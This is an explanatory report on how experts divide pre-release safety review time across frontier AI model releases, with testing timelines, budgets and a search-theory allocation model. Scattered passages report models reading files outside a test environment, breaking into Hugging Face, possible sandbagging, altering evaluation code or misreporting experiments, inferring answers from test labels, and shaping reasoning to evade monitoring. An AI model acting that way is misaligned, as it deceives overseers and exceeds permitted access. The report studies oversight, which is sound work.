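# Allocating expert review effort across frontier AI model releases

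## What a pre-release review is and who carries it out

A pre-release review is the testing and expert judgement that a developer, usually with some outside help, applies to an AI model before deciding whether to release it. The practice centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it stays within the limits its users set, and whether its safeguards work. Few people have the skills for this work, and new or altered models now arrive every few weeks, so developers, governments and independent testers have to choose which models specialists review and how much attention each one gets.

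A release here means making a new or changed model available to the public, to selected partners or for wide use inside the company that built it. The review before a release usually involves more than one examination. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described it as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing that leads up to the decision on whether to release.

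### One model from late training to launch

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, on 17 November 2026. The model's pre-release review is fairly easy to follow because one of the outside testers published its dates.

Testing starts during training, when the developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints. A system card is the public safety report that accompanies a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions these "snapshots" and a helpful-only version, which has no safeguards and so gives a better view of what the model can do. Safeguards are the measures that reduce harm from a capable model: training it to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on access, and security. Automated tests suit this stage because engineers can easily rerun them on each version. In one of OpenAI's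 automated tests for GPT-6.2, the model had to diagnose failed research experiments from their code and logs. In another, it had to shorten the time needed to train a small language model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, relays both descriptions from OpenAI's system card.

Employees usually work with a model before the public does. This internal use can have a gate, a point at which work or release must wait until a named person or body decides whether it may continue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, where alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developer and users intend.

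Specialist testing supplements the automated runs. Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights a biology test based on 21 unpublished experimental results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. The model had to estimate the probability that each experiment supported a given hypothesis, and it could not recall the answers from published papers. Such evidence helps determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's written framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the lower High threshold for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement.

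Outside testers worked in parallel. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for the biology testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit, received access on 26 October and could compare several configurations of the same checkpoint, including one without the biological classifiers, one without any biological safeguards, and others with the full protections meant for the public. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. In a test of whether a model will help evade the screening of DNA orders, the version without classifiers had refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November, and SecureBio found that the updated version refused every request even with the classifiers off. SecureBio completed its final report on 13 November, four days before launch.

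The versions with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so an ordinary user would probably have been refused with or without the repair. The repair strengthened a second layer of protection, which matters when somebody gets past the classifiers or has permission to work without them.

OpenAI published its written report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on launch day. It has sections on internal deployment, capabilities in each risk category, threat modelling and safeguards. As part of the release decision, OpenAI also set terms of access. It planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a smaller group that it approved separately.

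### Who the reviewers are, what they see and what they can stop

The developer's own safety teams carry out most of a pre-release review. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a similar pattern across the industry. These teams see more of a model than anyone else does. Anthropic's staff reviewed training data, analysed the model's internal workings and monitored how it behaved when colleagues used it. The developer also has the power to stop a release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company reviewing the model also gains from its launch.

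Government institutes bring knowledge of national security threats that private testers may lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describe the models' underlying ability, not the public product. AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026. A test by such an institute does not amount to official approval. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates February 2025, AISI wrote that it thought the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

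The third group consists of outside evaluators, many of them small specialist nonprofits. SecureBio covers biology, METR studies how far models can speed up AI research, among other things, and Apollo Research contributed alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra review. The developer decides what they see. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and says that their input contributes to launch decisions. One of its partners caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Outside evaluators cannot veto a release. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to use them, although the European Union's AI Act recommends them for large developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining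 power".

Finally, auditors examine the company as well as the model. They check whether the company follows its own safety procedures and whether its records support its claims. Their role in frontier AI is new. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The same month, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees, which is much closer than outside testers have normally had. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, and NPR's account of the two arrangements doesn't mention any power for auditors to halt a launch.

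Outside reviewers influence a release mainly through the developer's decisions. They have to report their findings while there is still time to act, and persuade people who would rather release the model.

### What experts do that a benchmark cannot

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a repeatable way of scoring them. It takes few resources to run and lets reviewers compare models, but its limits are clearest when a model does well. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have been trained on the test material, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Specialists then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into full compromises. OpenAI's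 Critical designation drew on both the benchmark results and the specialists' tests, and a perfect benchmark score alone could not have supported it.

Every test has to start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and by what steps. For example, AISI says that if the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the test should use prompts that an inexperienced person would write. AISI also found that performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Some threats are hard to turn into test questions. The GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, discusses the possibility of a model altering evaluation code or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments, which could look like ordinary work and pass review.

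Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. They rewrite prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on the kind of task being tested, or break its safeguards. A weak result after little elicitation may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Even a strong result can understate what a model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI still described the results as a minimum. The failed prediction also shows that expert forecasts can underestimate models.

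Reading transcripts reveals details that a score leaves out. In SecureBio's screening test, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping with the method. A grader can mark that as a refusal or as assistance. SecureBio judged it to be between the two, because the direct risk fell but the method could still work with a harmful input. Transcripts can also contain signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

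Someone also has to judge ambiguous results. When a version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, the company classified the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra are even less clear because they conflict. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects sandbagging, which is deliberate or trained underperformance on a test. A more mundane explanation is that the three groups measured different things. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone. For such cases, Steph Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends the questions of a scientific journal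 club: what did the experimenters measure, and which claims does the measurement support?

The remaining task, testing safeguards, has become more important. Until about 2025, a developer could argue that a model was safe because it was incapable of much harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in January of that year that researchers expected this argument to fail soon, after which safety would depend on countermeasures. GPT-6 Astra's safety does depend on them. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Whether the remaining 8.5% matters depends on the other layers of protection and on attacks not yet in the test set, which people have to look for.

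### What competes for review

When safety depends on safeguards, reviewers need to check the safeguards as well as any new model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two releases of a single underlying model: Fable for everyone, with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos for approved organisations. Because their protections differ, a reviewer has to treat them partly as different products. Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did, and somebody has to test Anthropic's claim that the protection is as robust as before.

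Such items accumulated quickly at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. On 7 October, the company published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an updated version of two existing models. For a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, it extended an earlier report with the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, the day SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol on 17 November. About a week later it released a variant tuned for everyday conversation, with its own threshold determinations, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. That variant handled harmful combinations of text and image better than GPT-6 Sol overall but slightly worse in the category of extremism. Because of small changes like these, reviewers cannot simply apply a model's results to a fine-tuned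 variant, meaning a version with extra training for a particular use.

Developers can change a model without retraining it, by connecting it to web search or other software, letting it take in longer documents, or adding images and sound. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends repeating safeguard tests when a developer adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. AISI would also retest after outside developments, such as a new method of getting around safeguards.

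Open-weight releases and internal use put different demands on reviewers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run the model and train it further. Classifiers on the developer's servers do not protect copies run elsewhere, and nobody can recall those copies. Internal use has no public launch date to prompt a review, but OpenAI counts unauthorised action by the model itself as a risk during development as well as after release.

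No group of specialists can examine all of this in depth, so each has to decide which release to take, whether to spend a day on automated tests or weeks on work by people who know the field, and which decision the findings can still change. Reviewers can easily forget that last question when a test is interesting in itself. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three decisions that evaluations inform: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should cover. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was able to inform the safeguards because OpenAI received the preliminary findings more than two weeks before launch. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after launch, when defenders were the people best placed to act on them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising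 organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

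## How much expert time there is for each release

OpenAI and Anthropic alone have launched models at least thirteen times since June 2026, roughly once every two weeks. OpenAI's launches run from GPT-5.6 Sol to the conversational variant of late November. Anthropic's include Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos. Models released together count as one launch. The count excludes Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, so a government institute that follows the whole industry has more to cover.

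The launches also come in clusters. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts with the launch on 3 September and records additions for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and for dots, an always-on agent product powered by Astra, on 29 September. Updated versions of Sol and Luna followed on 7 October, and three more launches came over the next seven weeks. The average gap is about two weeks, but three of the seven items fell within the fifteen days from 22 September to 7 October. A team just large enough for the average pace would have fallen behind during those fifteen days. Quiet weeks only partly make up for this, because reviewers can build tests in advance but can't examine a checkpoint until it exists.

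Some releases are less worrying than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 trails its Opus and Mythos models in almost every case. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, but it loosened one safeguard so that users at every access level can have Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Someone has to check that change even though Opus 5 is not the company's most capable model.

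One way to measure the work is in expert-weeks, each being one qualified specialist working on one review for one week. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, lists ten biological evaluations. For one of them, Anthropic recruited twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology, gave some of them the model and the others only the internet, and allowed each person up to 20 hours to write a detailed report on a novel biological workflow. That is up to 400 hours, or ten expert-weeks, not counting the graders' time. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the other group. There was no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor.

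Calendar time is just as tight. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate to evaluate most serious risks. A single team that spent 20 business days on each of the half-year's thirteen launches would need 52 weeks, twice the time available.

### How long outside testers get

Developers and evaluators publish their testing windows in scattered documents. miclchen gathered the figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The windows range from a few working days to about a month.

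| Model and launch | Outside tester | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's | miclchen |
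| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of evaluation; access began four weeks before launch | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
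| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week, for biology | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | "Limited" time for tests of monitoring, no figure | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report | SecureBio |

The time testers get has not fallen steadily. METR had a week for GPT-4.5 and three weeks for GPT-5 about six months later. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and its work on GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn took more than twice as long. The windows for Claude models did shrink over the winter, from AISI's eight days on Opus 4.5 to three working days on Opus 4.6. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers complained that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. They may well be right about their own work,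 but the published figures are too few and too different in kind to establish an industry trend.

Undisclosed testing times could bias the published figures in either direction. A developer that gave testers a month has a reason to publicise it, but evaluators may be more likely to mention their time when it was short, because a short window limits what they can conclude. Models that no outsider tested have no window to report, so an average of the published figures probably overstates what a typical release gets. Google DeepMind's only entry in miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in 2024. For some newer models, we know who did the testing but not how long it lasted. For example, METR examined Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AISI tested Opus 5 on simulated networks.

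### Why a week of access is less than a week of work

Even an accurate window is longer than the time available for testing. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to miclchen, so OpenAI had those results before the last of METR's four weeks. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Testers also have to connect the model to their own software, repair failed runs, read transcripts and write up their findings.

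A new checkpoint can also use up expert time. When the model changes during a review, testers either repeat their work or accept that some of it applies to a slightly different model. SecureBio had several checkpoints, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the one the group was told was representative of the launch version.

This is a particular problem for safeguards, which a developer may still be fixing in the final days before release. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside red-teaming, which OpenAI organised, had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

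The number of days also doesn't show how many people took part. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, which is probably more labour than a small nonprofit could supply in a year of such testing windows. Microsoft is not an independent tester, though. It is OpenAI's largest investor, according to miclchen.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an alignment testing group, received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take a significant amount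 of time to develop. It gave no formal assessment, and said in a statement in Anthropic's system card that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

In only three working days, AISI gave an early version of the model simulated work inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It found none. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Yet when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research very rarely or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

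Preparation probably explains the difference between the two groups. AISI already had tasks for comparing the new model with earlier ones, so three days were enough for a useful but narrow result. Apollo needed new experiments, and extra staff might not have helped much in ten days because people have to design, try and correct an experiment in that order. The groups also formed very different impressions of how often the model talked about tests, possibly because they used different checkpoints and scenarios.

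Anthropic's own staff were also short of time, and they used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could in principle use that position to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic judged that this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, but expects it to grow if hurried teams accept code changes they do not fully understand.

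Most of the automated tests of AI research ability were no longer informative by then. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that three months of better tooling would let the model replace an entry-level researcher. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Expert judgement can be used when a test stops working, but it is imprecise with so few experts and such wide disagreement.

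The amount of time in a trial can also change its result. Anthropic asked PhD-level scientists to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus and counted the critical errors:

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The errors fall as the days increase, so we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5 or its users had less time. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may account for some of the differences. This uncertainty did not affect the threshold decision, because all three averages were far above 1.8 errors, the level below which Anthropic would no longer have ruled out the higher level of danger. If an average were close to 1.8, one day more or less could change the decision.

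### Public budgets and staff

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million. In April 2026 the American government hired a director for CAISI and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now also serves as acting director. Other employees have left as well.

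Even so, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It can borrow specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce and test models in classified settings, which private evaluators generally cannot do.

However, forty evaluations could represent very different amounts of work. The total covers the centre's whole history up to that point and doesn't distinguish a week of expert red-teaming from a shorter examination. The agreements the centre signed that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after release. They give it access to more models but don't in themselves give it more people to test them. The centre has since stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders can't easily see how much it is getting done.

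### Computing power, access and new tests

More specialists would not remove all the limits on testing. Axios reports that evaluators often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly reach its usage cap. They then can't run large tests before launch. Bigger tests also need more computing power, and some have become too expensive to build.

Long tasks also use up calendar time. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked for 29 hours, with permission to use up to 64 subagents, before it broke into a browser. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so OpenAI had the model adapt its attack. A run of that length would take up about 15% of an eight-day window, and a tester who discovered a similar mistake on the last day would not have time to repeat the run.

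AISI ran into such limits with the same model. It completed four simpler tests of whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. In one, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such control could help a model hide what it is doing. But AISI did not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI wanted to use from long cyber simulations were missing. AISI could therefore warn that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but could not say whether it would. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's caveat that limited testing time had reduced the depth of the analysis.

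Specialists have to replace tests that are no longer useful, and testing windows don't include the time this takes. Many tests become saturated, meaning that models score too highly for their results to show differences in ability. OpenAI retired two cyber tests for this reason in its review of GPT-6 Astra, and Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. For three new biology tests, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory data and surveyed 14 outside experts to help choose the danger thresholds. It also retired an older protein test, partly because it found in transcripts that some checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software.

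New cyber tests can be expensive to build. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, a tenth to a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. One AI company dismissed his concern and suggested letting its model find new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but the model might probe systems without their owners' consent.

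Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks that short windows, restricted access and costly tests all result from the arrangement being voluntary. A group that insists on another week or a higher usage cap has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

### Whether automation can make up for short windows

A developer can reasonably argue that the final window matters less if most of the testing has already happened. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 at several points in its training, with and without safety training, and based its assessment of dangerous abilities on the highest score any version achieved. Automation also let Anthropic hold more test conversations than any human team could have held in the weeks before a launch. It used an earlier Claude model to conduct and score about 2,400 of them. In a separate audit, it ran about fifty rounds of twenty automated investigators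 and used each round's findings to guide the next.

The same audits also show that this approach can miss weaknesses. In a small pilot, Anthropic had an automated investigator test Opus 4.6 while the model operated a desktop computer. The model put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet, and the pilot found other kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so the weakness was probably already there when Anthropic released that model. Running more text conversations would not necessarily have uncovered it, because someone had to think of testing a different way of using the model.

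In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz complains that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outsiders need more than a few days. He adds that he would probably have accepted the release if the testing had been adequate, so his objection is mainly to the evidence. Outside testers are most useful when they do not share the developer's blind spots, and more automated tests from the same company cannot fully replace that.

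Giving outsiders earlier access would address this more directly. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a smart misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, so evaluators should not wait for the public launch. Axios describes a later example, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Earlier access would also have given Apollo more time to develop its experiments on Opus 4.6. But outsiders would then have more versions to examine. Anthropic found that some training versions of Opus 4.6 did better on biological and other weapons tests while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests, so outsiders who tested only one could miss the most dangerous ability.

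## Dividing a fixed amount of review effort between releases

Earlier access would give outside testers more time with each model, but not more specialists. A team that can't review everything in depth has to take time away from one release to give it to another. Naval planners face a similar problem when they divide a few hours of searching between the places where a target might be. Their mathematics applies fairly well to model review. It gives a simple rule, and finding the numbers to put into it is most of the difficulty.

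### A worked example with three releases

Suppose that with probability pᵢ, release i has a latent flaw, meaning a dangerous property that is present at release but undiscovered. If reviewers miss the flaw, it causes a loss Lᵢ. If they find it, the developer repairs it or withholds the model, and no loss occurs. Before any review, the expected loss is pᵢLᵢ.

Reviewers who spend xᵢ expert-weeks on release i find its flaw, if it has one, with probability 1 − exp(−kᵢxᵢ), where kᵢ measures how quickly they find flaws of that kind. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives this formula for a vehicle that searches an area along a random path. On each short stretch, the vehicle has the same chance of finding a target that is still undiscovered. Later stretches add less because the vehicle may already have found the target. Braga credits the formula to Bernard Koopman, whose *The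 Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) is an early paper on dividing search effort. Braga treats the formula as a cautious estimate, since a systematic search without overlaps would do better. Reviewers overlap too, for example when two of them try the same jailbreak. Iida (1984) gave every location its own detection rate and reward, much as each release here has its own kᵢ and Lᵢ.

The expected loss left after the reviews is the sum of pᵢLᵢ exp(−kᵢxᵢ) over all releases. The team wants to minimize that sum with a fixed total number of weeks.

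Additional time on release i removes expected loss at a rate of kᵢpᵢLᵢ exp(−kᵢxᵢ) per week. If the last week on one release removes five units and the last week on another removes two, the team can lower the total expected loss by moving time from the second to the first until the rates are equal. In the best split, therefore, every reviewed release has the same rate, λ, and a release gets no time if its initial rate is below λ. Setting kᵢpᵢLᵢ exp(−kᵢxᵢ) = λ gives xᵢ = ln(kᵢpᵢLᵢ/λ)/kᵢ for each reviewed release. The team chooses λ so that the weeks add up to the total available. *The Theory of Search* treats the search version as a convex programming problem, which standard methods can solve.

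The numbers in this example are illustrative. Releases A, B and C have expected losses of 100, 20 and 1 units. The detection rate k is 0.25 for all three, so one week of review finds a flaw 22% of the time and four weeks find it 63% of the time. The team has 12 expert-weeks.

| Split | Weeks on A | Weeks on B | Weeks on C | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 121 |
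| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 44.5 |
| Everything on A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 26.0 |
| In proportion to expected loss | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 21.5 |
| Best | 9.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 21.0 |

Because k is the same for A and B, the best split leaves the same expected loss on both: 100 exp(−0.25a) = 20 exp(−0.25b), where a and b are the weeks spent on each. This gives a − b = 4 ln 5, or about 6.4 weeks. Since a + b = 12, A gets about 9.2 weeks and B gets about 2.8. Each then has about 10 units of expected loss left, which further review would initially reduce by about 2.5 units per week. Review of C would initially remove only 0.25 units per week, so C gets no time.

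The team doesn't need to know in advance how long it will have. It can spend the first 6.4 weeks on A, then divide its time evenly between A and B, and start on C after about 30 weeks. If the work stops early, the time already spent will still have been divided in the best possible way. Braga calls a search plan with this property uniformly optimal. The plan works only if all three models are available from the start, but in practice they arrive at different times and form a queue.

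Braga's own example has a similar result. A searcher has two hours to cover four areas, which contain the target with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Splitting the time equally gives a 39% chance of finding the target. The best split gives a chance of just over 45% and leaves the least likely area unsearched.

Reviewers should go where their work would remove the most risk, but a common mistake is to send them where the risk is highest. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) illustrates the difference with two invented companies. Scatterco has 90 units of risk, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement removes only 20 units. Millco has 80 units, and the same £5,000 removes 60. In the three-release example, suppose that reviewers barely know how to find A's kind of flaw, and that k for A is 0.02. The first week on A would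 remove 2 units and the first week on B would remove 4.4, so the team should start with B. It might also help to spend some time developing a better test for A.

The same reasoning applies to dividing money between kinds of evidence. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) considers an AI evaluation budget split between cheap automated scores and expensive, trusted labels. The split is efficient when another dollar spent on either would reduce uncertainty by the same amount. In the paper's study, about 5% of the items had expensive labels, but the best share would have been about 17%.

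### When a review cannot change the decision

The example assumes that somebody acts on the reviewers' findings. In decision analysis, the value of information is what evidence is worth to someone making a choice, an idea that Ronald Howard developed in 1966. To calculate it, we compare the choice a developer would make without the review to the choice it would make after each possible finding. If no finding would change the choice, the review has no value for that decision.

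Suppose that a launch would bring a benefit of 30 units, that a flaw would cause a loss of 100, and that there is no time for repairs. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, a developer with no review would launch and expect to gain 20 units. A four-week review has a 63% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the review finds it, the developer would withhold the model and avoid a net loss of 70, so the review is worth 0.1 × 0.63 × 70, or about 4.4 units.

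Suppose instead that the chance of a flaw is 90%. Without a review, the developer would withhold the model. If reviewers spent four weeks on it and found nothing, the chance of a flaw would still be 77%, and the developer should still withhold the model. The review therefore has no value for this decision, even though this release is much more dangerous than the first one. A review would also have no value if the developer planned to launch regardless of the findings. Likewise, a more precise error count in Anthropic's virus trial with Claude Opus 4.6 would not have changed the threshold decision.

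Reviewers may still learn from such a review that a test has stopped working, or get a better estimate of pᵢ for the next model in the series. A team that considers only the current decision will put too little effort into this kind of learning. Waiting can also be valuable in itself, particularly before an irreversible release.

### Complications in real reviews

Reviewers usually need setup time before they can find anything, as Apollo Research did with Opus 4.6. If every reviewed release in the example needs two weeks of setup, splitting the 12 weeks between A and B leaves an expected loss of 33.9, while spending them all on A leaves 29.2. Reviewing only A is better once setup takes longer than about 1.2 weeks. Short reviews of many releases are therefore a poor use of experts' time unless somebody has built the tests beforehand.

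There is also more reason to concentrate effort on one release when the findings apply to others. If A and B are products built on the same underlying model and share a flaw, 12 weeks of work on one protects both, and the expected loss falls to about 7. A release that looks minor may therefore deserve a deep review if the developer plans to build several others on it. This benefit disappears when the flaw is in something that differs between the products, such as the classifiers.

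Experts can't easily switch fields. Suppose six of the 12 weeks belong to cyber specialists who can review only A, and the other six to biologists who can review only B. The remaining expected loss is then 27.8. The last cyber week reduces this loss about five times as much as the last biology week, so the team's next hire should be a cyber specialist. The equal-return rule still holds within each field.

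The largest problem is that nobody knows pᵢ, and the developer, which is best placed to estimate it, gains from a quick launch. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026) analyses a related case, in which a funder can't rely on a recipient's account of a project because the recipient always wants more money. Liu finds that the best arrangement gives better projects more at the start but less after a bad review. Reviewers could similarly give a lighter review to a developer that reports low risk, but respond more severely if a spot check contradicts the report. They can also run a screening suite that takes little effort before deciding where to send the experts.

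The best split in the example allows for fairly large errors in the estimated losses. An equal split would have been better only if C's expected loss were above 38 instead of 1. An error of that size is possible if losses have a heavy tail, where a few extreme cases account for most of the total. For example, C's expected loss of 1 could come from a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 100,000 units. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be 100 and C would be as dangerous as A. A few dozen past releases are too few to tell which probability is right.

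### Reviewing some releases at random

If the team follows the best split every time, it will never review releases like C. It will find no flaws in them, so its low estimate of their risk will appear correct. The estimate may well be right, but the team will have collected no evidence for it.

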